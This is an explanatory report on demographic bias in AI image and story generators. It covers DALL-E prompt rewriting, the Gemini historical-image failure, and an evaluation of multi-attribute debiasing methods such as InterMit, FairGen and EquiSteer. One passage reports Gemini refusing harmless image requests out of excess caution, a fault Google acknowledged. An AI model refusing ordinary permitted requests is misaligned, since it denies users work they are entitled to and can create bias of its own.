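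### Rewriting prompts for diversity

OpenAI has deliberately added demographic words to prompts. In 2022, it changed DALL-E 2 so that prompts such as "A photo of a CEO" produced more varied people, Weights & Biases reported at the time. Researchers soon noticed that the product seemed to be covertly adding "black" or "female" to some prompts, according to a *New Scientist* report listed by the AI Incident Database.

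OpenAI described the method more openly for DALL-E 3. When a user asks ChatGPT for "a portrait of a veterinarian", ChatGPT writes a longer prompt and sends it to the image generator. In early trials, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI then tuned ChatGPT's instructions so it would describe a wider range of people whenever the user hadn't specified what they should look like.

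OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting prompts can change their meaning, introduce new biases and go against what the user wants. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to non-human things. The system card also gives one example of spillover between people in the same picture, which doesn't show how common the effect is. The prompt described a woman playing the violin beside a man playing the guitar. When the man was described as "Asian", the violinist tended to look Asian too, but when he was described as "African", her appearance did not follow his.

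The card reports scores for how well several versions of the system followed OpenAI's guidelines for rewriting prompts. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Tuning the instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second language model to revise the prompt raised it to as high as 77.1. OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0 because the alternatives were slower and more complex.

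None of these scores shows how many women, Black people or old people appeared in the pictures before and after. OpenAI had also found a skew towards young people, but the evaluations the card describes cover only gender and race, so they would not have measured any side effect on age.

### Gemini and the false history pictures

In February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini app. Within about three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that the app apparently refused to depict white people, as Gizmodo (2024) reported. On 22 February, Google suspended the app's ability to generate images of people.

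The next day, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. To reduce bias, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but it had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. If it mainly refused requests for white people, this caution created a racial bias of its own. Google published no counts for either fault and did not say whether the tuning involved hidden prompt rewriting, as at OpenAI, or changes to the model.

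Beyond the historical errors, Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described pictures that often downplayed or ignored White people. Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reported that some critics blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw a well-meant but imperfect attempt to show variety. In a memo quoted by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had shown bias and called this "completely unacceptable".

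Raghavan nevertheless defended the default. He argued that Gemini has users all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players, or a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But he said a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people from a particular historical period, should get what they asked for. This answers the objection to diversity defaults in general, since a mix of ethnicities that suits a prompt for dog walkers need not suit a prompt for Vikings, but it does not excuse a product that fails to distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

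### How much accuracy is lost?

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured the problem with 756 test cases, each a group of participants in a historical event. GPT-4o used Wikipedia passages to label the races or genders present in each group. Two people checked 130 of the cases and found about 93% of the labels correct.

The researchers asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to depict each group, with and without a request for diversity. One request was the "if all individuals can be …" phrase that Shen and colleagues tested under the name Ethical Intervention. A classifier then labelled seven racial groups and two genders. The results for DALL-E 3, with the published differences converted into groups per picture, were:

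| Addition to the prompt | Surplus racial groups per picture | Racial accuracy (%) | Surplus genders per picture | Gender accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 64.9 | 0.10 | 78.4 |
| "from diverse … groups" | 2.0 | 56.6 | 0.43 | 71.7 |
| "if all individuals can be …" | 2.2 | 56.4 | 0.42 | 69.7 |
| The same phrase, plus retrieved facts | 1.0 | 69.5 | 0.02 | 79.3 |

Accuracy here is the share of all possible groups that the picture correctly includes or leaves out. Both requests for diversity made the pictures less accurate. DALL-E 3 already showed too many racial groups without them, so the requests worsened an existing problem. Racial accuracy fell less on Stable Diffusion, from 63.7% to between 58.6% and 60.8%.

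Divergence from real diversity levels rose by about 13 percentage points on average, so the paper's headline figure, a 181.66% increase, makes the damage sound larger than it was. That figure is the mean of the four percentage increases for DALL-E 3, and gender contributes most to it because the gender surplus started close to zero. The gender results for the "from diverse … groups" prompt are identical for the two image generators, probably because of a copying error.

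In the last row, a language model looked up the historical facts and added them to the prompt. Accuracy rose above its original level, so a request for diversity need not reduce accuracy if the system checks the context first. But the test favours this method, because Wikipedia supplied both the added facts and the correct answers.

Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, tested whether image models show too little diversity where the prompt allows it or too much where it does not. They used 60 prompts, from "farmer" to "pope", with 100 pictures each. Adobe Firefly was the most prone to inappropriate diversity but had the best combined score, because most other models, including DALL-E 3 and Google's Imagen 3, showed too narrow a range of people. That score weights the two errors equally, which may not suit a user who wants historical pictures.

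The best results came from having a language model decide which attributes a prompt leaves open, then writing suitable ones into the prompt. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, this improved both diversity and appropriateness. But the test used only 60 prompts, and some of the labels are doubtful. For example, the benchmark lists "olympic medal winner" among the prompts with a fixed race, so it would penalise a model for showing medallists of different races.

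### Stories with almost no female animals

Language models that write stories may avoid gender bias in another way, by leaving gender out. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, asked six of them to continue a story that began with a talking animal saying it must go somewhere. They varied the animal, the place and the randomness of the output, collected 23,800 stories and recorded the pronouns for the animal. For comparison, they used 1,327 stories by people who had answered an almost identical prompt from *The Pudding*, a data journalism outlet. The last column, calculated from the published figures, leaves out animals without a gender:

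| Author | Neutral or no pronoun (%) | Male (%) | Female (%) | Female share of gendered animals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 22 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 40.2 | 2.8 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6 | 62.7 | 1.7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| People | 46.7 | 39.8 | 13.4 | 25 |

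Only 8 of 3,400 bears and 19 of 3,400 dogs were female. Neutral references were almost always "it" or just the animal's name, since the models hardly ever used "they" for a single animal.

The human writers had only a river setting, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories. In those, 65.6% of the animals had no gender, 31.6% were male and 2.8% were female. The models used about a fifth fewer male animals than the human writers and nearly four-fifths fewer female ones. Animals with no gender replaced both, but mostly females.

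The researchers speculate that developers use neutrality as a guardrail against gender bias. Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, calls this a hypothesis in the University of Washington's announcement of the study, *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (UW News, August 2026). The study does not compare a model before and after such a guardrail was added, so it cannot show that the guardrail caused the shortage of female animals.

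Differences between the models also complicate the argument that neutrality erases female characters. OLMo 3 was by far the most neutral, yet its gendered animals were female nearly as often as those in the human stories. GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and had very few female animals. Six models are too few to settle the question, but neutrality does not by itself determine how many of the gendered characters are female.

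### What outsiders can check in 2026

Walsh told UW News that the models are largely proprietary, so researchers "can only poke at them from the outside". OpenAI's accounts from 2022 and 2023 and Google's from 2024 describe older products, so they are not a reliable guide to what image products do to prompts or training data in late 2026. Open models are easier to examine. Park and colleagues published the default system prompts of four of them, so anyone with enough computing power can generate images from the same requests with and without those instructions and count who appears in each set.

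## Can several biases be reduced together?

A mitigation can reduce several biases at once if it targets all of them. Recent methods have made gender and race much more balanced in the same images, and one method also did this for age and body type. The evidence is weaker for combinations of attributes, such as older Black women, and weakest for attributes the developers did not target.

A set of images can have equal shares of men and women and equal shares of each race at the same time. If a program picks each person's gender and race independently at random, and the image generator follows both choices, a large batch will have nearly equal shares of each gender, each race and each combination of the two. In Luo and colleagues' tennis-player example, balancing race alone cut the share of women to 38.4%. Asking for men and women equally often within each race would bring it back to 50%.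 Attributes that the program does not pick, such as age, could still shift.

Conflicts arise because methods cannot control several attributes perfectly, and because developers have other goals, such as image quality. Four recent approaches differ in how they handle this:

| Method | How it handles several attributes | Attributes it balanced together | Check on untargeted attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
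| InterMit | Balances one at a time, choosing the next by its predicted benefit | Two to five out of eight | Predicts side effects, but the final scores omit them |
| FairGen | Trains a small adapter for each group and keeps gender and race adapters separate | Gender and race | None reported |
| Embedding Arithmetic | Adds a direction for a combination such as "Black woman" | Gender and race | Race, for a gender-only version |
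| EquiSteer | Replaces the signal for each attribute in the attention layers | Gender, race, age and body type | None reported |

### Choosing which attribute to balance next

Shukla and colleagues built InterMit on top of BiasConnect, their tool for estimating side effects. The user lists the attributes that matter, sets a target for each and gives them priority weights that add up to 1. InterMit then works as follows:

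1. It measures the bias of each listed attribute from 0 to 1, multiplies it by the attribute's priority and adds up the results. This is the overall score.
2. If the overall score is below a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.35, it stops.
3. Otherwise, it uses BiasConnect's matrix of Intersectional Sensitivity scores, which estimate how much balancing one attribute would reduce the bias of another.
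4. For each attribute that it could balance, it multiplies the sensitivity scores by the priorities and adds them up. It chooses the attribute with the highest sum.
5. It balances that attribute, generates new images and returns to step 1.

The sum in step 4 is the predicted fall in the overall score. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a user gives gender a priority of 0.6 and age a priority of 0.4, and that their biases start at 0.8 and 0.6. The overall score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.72. The sensitivity matrix might be:

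| Attribute to balance | Effect on gender (priority 0.6) | Effect on age (priority 0.4) | Effect on clothing (priority 0) | Predicted fall in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | +0.7 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Age | +0.1 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Ethnicity | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.5 | 0.40 |

InterMit would balance ethnicity first, even though the user did not list it. If the predictions are right, gender bias falls to 0.4 and age bias to 0.2, so the overall score falls to 0.32 and InterMit stops. But the gender split is still 70:30. Clothing has also become much less balanced, but this does not affect the overall score because clothing has no priority.

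The published experiments include similar choices. In one test on Stable Diffusion 3.5, gender had a priority of 0.65 for accountants, with the rest divided between clothing and environment. InterMit balanced clothing, ethnicity and emotion, but never gender directly. The overall score ended at 0.25, so gender bias was at most 0.25 / 0.65 = 0.38, a gender split of about 69:31.

### How good is the evidence for InterMit?

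Shukla and colleagues compared InterMit with ITI-GEN on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each of 26 occupations, they selected two to five attributes at random and gave them equal priority. The average overall score was 0.33 with InterMit and 0.52 with ITI-GEN. InterMit balanced 2.38 attributes on average, compared with 3.15 for ITI-GEN.

This comparison cannot show that InterMit's way of choosing attributes is better, because the two methods also differed in how they changed the images. InterMit added words to the prompt, such as "working outdoors", while ITI-GEN learned its additions from reference images. Shukla and colleagues also had to override ITI-GEN's normal limit of three attributes, so some of its poor results may come from using it in a way its developers didn't intend.

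The difference in steps overstates InterMit's advantage. ITI-GEN always balances every attribute on the list, so its 3.15 steps are just the average length of the list. InterMit needs fewer steps partly because it stops at the threshold, and any method that balances one attribute at a time could use the same rule. The step count also leaves out the sensitivity matrix, which requires 1,296 images for a single occupation before the first step.

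A fairer test would use the same prompt changes in both arms and vary only the order of the attributes. Some individual results suggest the order can help. For accountants, InterMit balanced two attributes and ended at 0.28, the same score ITI-GEN reached by balancing all four. But for social workers, ITI-GEN did better, at 0.18 compared with InterMit's 0.24.

The threshold also allows substantial bias. For a single attribute with two values and an equal-shares target, a score of 0.35 is a split of 67.5 to 32.5. With three attributes of equal priority, InterMit could stop when two are perfectly balanced and everyone has the same value of the third, because the overall score would be 1/3. In some cases, InterMit did not reach the threshold. The score for chefs was still 0.69 after it had balanced both requested attributes, emotion and disability. The generator may not draw a group that is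 added to the prompt, or the labelling model may not recognise it.

### Keeping gender and race adapters separate

In *FairGen*, Jiang, Li and colleagues train a small adapter for each group, such as "female" or "Black", and attach it to the cross-attention layers. (Another method from 2025 has the same name.) Training needs no photographs or attribute classifier. The adapter learns to make the network respond to a neutral prompt as if the prompt had named the group:

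target noise estimate = ε(neutral) + η × [ε(group) − ε(neutral)]

Here η sets the strength of the change. To generate an image, the program draws a group at random from the target distribution and switches on that group's adapter.

With two attributes, a race adapter could undo part of what a gender adapter does. Jiang and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training that pushes the adapters for different attributes towards right angles. Their test on Stable Diffusion 2.1 used 100 occupations:

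| Version | Combined gender and race discrepancy | Match to the prompt (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.214 | 0.35 |
| Adapters without the penalty | 0.143 | 0.29 |
| Adapters with the penalty | 0.047 | 0.36 |

Without the penalty, the adapters removed only a third of the discrepancy and made the images match their prompts less well. Adding it raised the reduction to more than three-quarters and prevented the loss in prompt matching. This is good evidence that interference between attributes matters and that developers can reduce it. However, the penalty only protects attributes that have adapters, so it doesn't stop a gender adapter from changing age when age has no adapter.

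The scores are weaker evidence of joint balance, because what the combined discrepancy measures is unclear. For race alone, the unmodified model's distance from equal shares was 0.384. Each race's gap from its equal share is the sum of the gaps for its men and its women, so the distance across all eight combinations of gender and race is at least 0.384 / √2 = 0.27. The published figure of 0.214 is too low, unless the images or prompts were different. The joint fine-tuning by Shen and colleagues is clearer evidence, since it cut their score for the eight combinations from 84% to 24% of its maximum.

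### Adding a direction to the prompt

*Embedding Arithmetic* uses a simpler method. To find the direction for "female", the researchers subtract CLIP's embedding of a prompt such as "doctor" from its embedding of "female doctor", and average the differences over ten occupations. They do the same for "male", four races and all eight combinations of gender and race. For each image, the program picks one of these directions at random and adds it to the prompt's embedding.

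The researchers tested a version that varies only gender and another that varies gender and race. The gender-only version shows what happens to race when a mitigation does not target it. They measured diversity by entropy, which is 0 if everyone belongs to one group and 1 if all groups are equally common:

| Model and occupation | Gender: no mitigation | Gender: gender only | Gender: both | Race: no mitigation | Race: gender only | Race: both |
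|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1, firefighter | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| FLUX.1, mechanic | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| FLUX.1, flight attendant | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| FLUX.1, nurse | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| SD 3.5, firefighter | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| SD 3.5, mechanic | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.96 |
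| SD 3.5, flight attendant | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| SD 3.5, nurse | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.98 |

Balancing gender alone raised racial diversity in three cases, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. With 100 images per case, most of these changes could be due to chance, so there is little sign that balancing gender affects racial diversity in either direction. Racial diversity stayed very low when only gender was balanced, but rose sharply in every case when both attributes were targeted.

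For nurses on FLUX.1, varying race as well as gender gave a worse gender balance than varying gender alone. The gender split was entirely one-sided without mitigation, about 63:37 with the gender-only version, and 82:18 when the method also varied race. One possible reason is that the researchers scale all their directions to the same length. Only part of the direction for "Asian man" makes a person look more masculine, and that part may be too weak to overcome a strong association. In another test, carpenters turned into women at a strength of about 0.75, while nurses turned into men only at about 1.5, above the 1.25 used in the main experiment. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because adding race slightly improved the gender balance of nurses on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

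### Four attributes in the attention layers

*EquiSteer* reports the broadest joint test of these methods, covering gender, race, age and body type. For each attribute, it takes four steps in the cross-attention layers:

1. It checks at the first denoising step whether the prompt already specifies the attribute, and leaves that attribute alone if so.
2. If not, it picks a value at random, such as "elderly".
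3. It removes everything in the layer's output that lies along any of the attribute's directions.
4. It adds the direction for the chosen value, at the strength typical of prompts that name it.

The next table shows the average distance of each group's share from equal shares, in percentage points, over eight occupations. The "alone" columns come from separate tests that targeted one attribute at a time:

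| Attribute | SDXL: no mitigation | SDXL: alone | SDXL: all four | SANA: no mitigation | SANA: alone | SANA: all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 38.1 | 7.5 | 1.2 | 47.3 | 9.7 | 0.9 |
| Race | 19.2 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 23.7 | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| Age | 27.6 | 11.5 | 15.8 | 38.7 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| Body type | 31.7 | 22.0 | 16.2 | 39.1 | 23.1 | 17.8 |

The method reduced all four biases on both models. The paper concludes that adding attributes does not materially worsen any of them, but race on SANA is an exception. The race gap there was 7.4 points when the method targeted only gender and race, and 11.1 points when it targeted all four attributes. The gap grew in all eight occupations, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Targeting race alone left a gap smaller than 7.4 points, but the unmodified model's race gap was also smaller in that test (17.8 points instead of 23.7), so that result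 is not fully comparable with the others.

Overlapping directions could explain the increase. EquiSteer processes the attributes one after another in each layer. If the directions for age or body type overlap with those for race, removing them also removes some of the race signal that the method has just added. FairGen's penalty addresses this kind of interference, whereas EquiSteer calculates each attribute's directions separately.

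Averages over occupations also hide failures. For technicians on SDXL, the body type gap fell only from 44.4 to 41.0 points, which is still close to the maximum, so nearly all of them had the same build. Because the paper measures each attribute separately, the results do not show whether, for instance, most of the elderly people are men. EquiSteer chooses each attribute independently at random, which should prevent this if the generator follows every combination equally well, but that needs testing.

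### Early or late in the denoising process?

*LightFair* changes the text encoder instead of the image network. In CLIP's embedding space, the prompt for a CEO lies closer to pictures of men, and the prompt for a nurse closer to pictures of women. Across 80 occupations, a larger gap between a prompt's distances to the two groups was associated with a stronger gender bias in the generated images. LightFair therefore trains a small add-on that moves each neutral prompt to a point equally far from the average picture of each group.

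The paper proves that equal distances produce equal shares under certain assumptions, but real models don't seem to meet them. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) tested LightFair on six occupations with Stable Diffusion 2.1. Gender imbalance fell from 0.85 to 0.33 and racial imbalance from 0.63 to 0.40, still far from equal shares. Even if the theorem held exactly, equal distances for gender and for race would guarantee only marginal balance, not balance across combinations of the two, because each condition concerns one attribute.

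The two papers disagree about when demographic attributes form. LightFair uses its modified encoder only in the later denoising steps, on the premise that early steps determine broad structure and later ones determine the details that distinguish groups. The 2026 method, Text Embedding Steering, starts early because its developers found that late changes mostly affected local details. It achieved better balance than LightFair, at 0.26 for gender and 0.15 for race, but the two methods differ in too many other ways for this result to show when the attributes form.

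The timing probably matters more as more attributes are targeted. A late change may be enough to alter a face, but body type, posture and setting depend on the layout, which forms early. An early change can affect all of these, but it also has more chances to alter other attributes unintentionally. The numerical results for Text Embedding Steering cover gender and race separately, and its developers leave broader combinations of attributes to future work.

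### Twenty-four groups and 48 images

Joint balance is hard to measure because the number of groups multiplies with each added attribute. Two genders, three age groups and four races make 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 groups. A set of 48 images, which Shukla and colleagues use for each prompt, leaves two images per group. The same set has 24 images for each gender, 16 for each age group and 12 for each race, so an audit of single attributes can look adequate while providing almost no information about combinations.

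Random variation is large in a sample of 48 images. If a generator picks each of the 24 groups with equal probability, the chance that a particular group is missing is (23/24)^48, or about 13%. On average, three groups will be missing even though the generator is perfectly balanced. A 95% chance of seeing every group at least once requires about 145 images, and measuring one group's share to within a percentage point requires about 1,500.

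A developer can avoid the missing groups by writing one prompt for each combination and generating equal numbers of images from each, as InterMit does. The number of prompts then multiplies with each added attribute. For images of mechanics, InterMit balanced body type, emotion, clothing, age and ethnicity, which have 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 432 combinations, nine times as many as the standard set of 48 images could cover. EquiSteer's four attributes have 90 combinations, so 1,000 images per occupation would provide only about 11 for each combination.

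None of this helps a user who asks for four pictures, since four people can represent at most four of the 24 groups. The program can still balance the groups across many requests, but only if it chooses them at random or keeps track of its earlier choices, instead of showing every user the same four.

Pooling occupations can also hide bias, because opposite skews cancel out. *EquiSteer* reports a test of FairImagen on SDXL in which the gender split was 9.8 points from equal across all images, but an average of 37.2 points from equal within individual occupations. The paper's own method was 0.8 and 17.3 points from equal on the same measures.

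### Costs in image quality

Most published quality scores show small losses, but few come from tests that targeted several attributes. EquiSteer's scores, for example, come from tests that targeted only gender. On 30,000 COCO captions, its images matched the prompts about as well as the unmodified models' images did. Many of these captions mention a man or a woman, so the method should do nothing, and others describe scenes without people. The scores therefore provide little evidence of how well EquiSteer preserves quality in portraits when it changes four attributes at once.

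*Embedding Arithmetic* used a more direct check, averaging three vision-language models' estimates of the probability that the person in each image had the requested occupation. When the method varied gender and race together, this probability fell for mechanics from 0.64 to 0.60 on FLUX.1 and from 0.69 to 0.61 on Stable Diffusion 3.5. For the other three occupations, it stayed about the same or rose slightly. The probability dropped sharply at steering strengths above about 3.

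InterMit's images scored 0.82 for quality, compared with 0.73 for ITI-GEN's. The difference probably reflects the mitigation methods more than the choice of attributes, because InterMit only changed the prompt. FairGen's quality scores are hard to interpret because the paper treats higher BRISQUE values as better, although BRISQUE measures visual distortion and lower values normally mean better images.

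Quality can also become less equal between groups. LightFair treats equal quality as a separate goal from equal shares, since a model could draw as many women as men but draw the women less well. Counting the people in the images would not reveal this difference. In the comparison that included LightFair and Text Embedding Steering, EntiGen, a method that adds a request for diversity to the prompt, reduced racial imbalance from 0.63 to 0.55. But the gap between races in how well the images matched their prompts grew from 2.06 to 3.07, more than the variation between runs would explain.

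### When two goals conflict

Methods that balance images for neutral prompts can fail to follow explicit requests. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Fair Diffusion produced a man in only 47% of images when the prompt specified one, compared with 99% for the unmodified model. EquiSteer largely prevents this with a check on the prompt. It produced the requested man about 73% of the time without the check and over 99% with it.

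The check depends on a threshold, and moving the threshold trades one goal against the other. On SANA, the results for gender were:

| Threshold, relative to the default | Gender gap on neutral prompts (points) | Requests for a man that produced one (%) | Requests for a woman that produced one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.3 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 7.0 | 100 | 89.5 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 55.5 | 59.0 |

At twice the default threshold, the check rarely detects a gender named in the prompt, so the method treats nearly every request as neutral and generates the wrong gender almost half the time. The best threshold also differs by model and attribute. On SDXL, doubling the threshold improved the gender balance with almost no side effects. For race on the same model, it did not improve the balance, and the share of images showing the requested race fell from 86% to 62%.

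These tests also raise doubts about the size of EquiSteer's main results. At the default threshold on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gender gap is 5.1 points in the main experiment but 25.3 points in the threshold test, although both used the same occupations and prompt template. The threshold test used fewer images, but chance could not produce a difference that large.

EquiSteer checks each attribute separately, but each check applies to the whole image, which is a problem when a prompt describes several people. In the prompt "a female doctor and a nurse", the word "female" can switch off gender balancing for the nurse as well. EquiSteer could still vary the race of both people, because race has its own check. That might counter the pattern Park and colleagues found, in which prompts that specified a gender or age produced a narrower range of ethnicities.

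When reducing one bias increases another, developers have to decide how to weigh the two. InterMit makes this decision explicit through its priorities, but its weighted sum allows an improvement on one attribute to offset any loss on another. If gender has a priority of 0.9 and age has 0.1, a fall of 0.1 in gender bias cancels out a rise of 0.9 in age bias. A developer who considers some losses unacceptable could set a limit for each attribute and reject any step that exceeds it. The sensitivity matrix already contains the predictions needed for this rule, including those for attributes that the user did not list.
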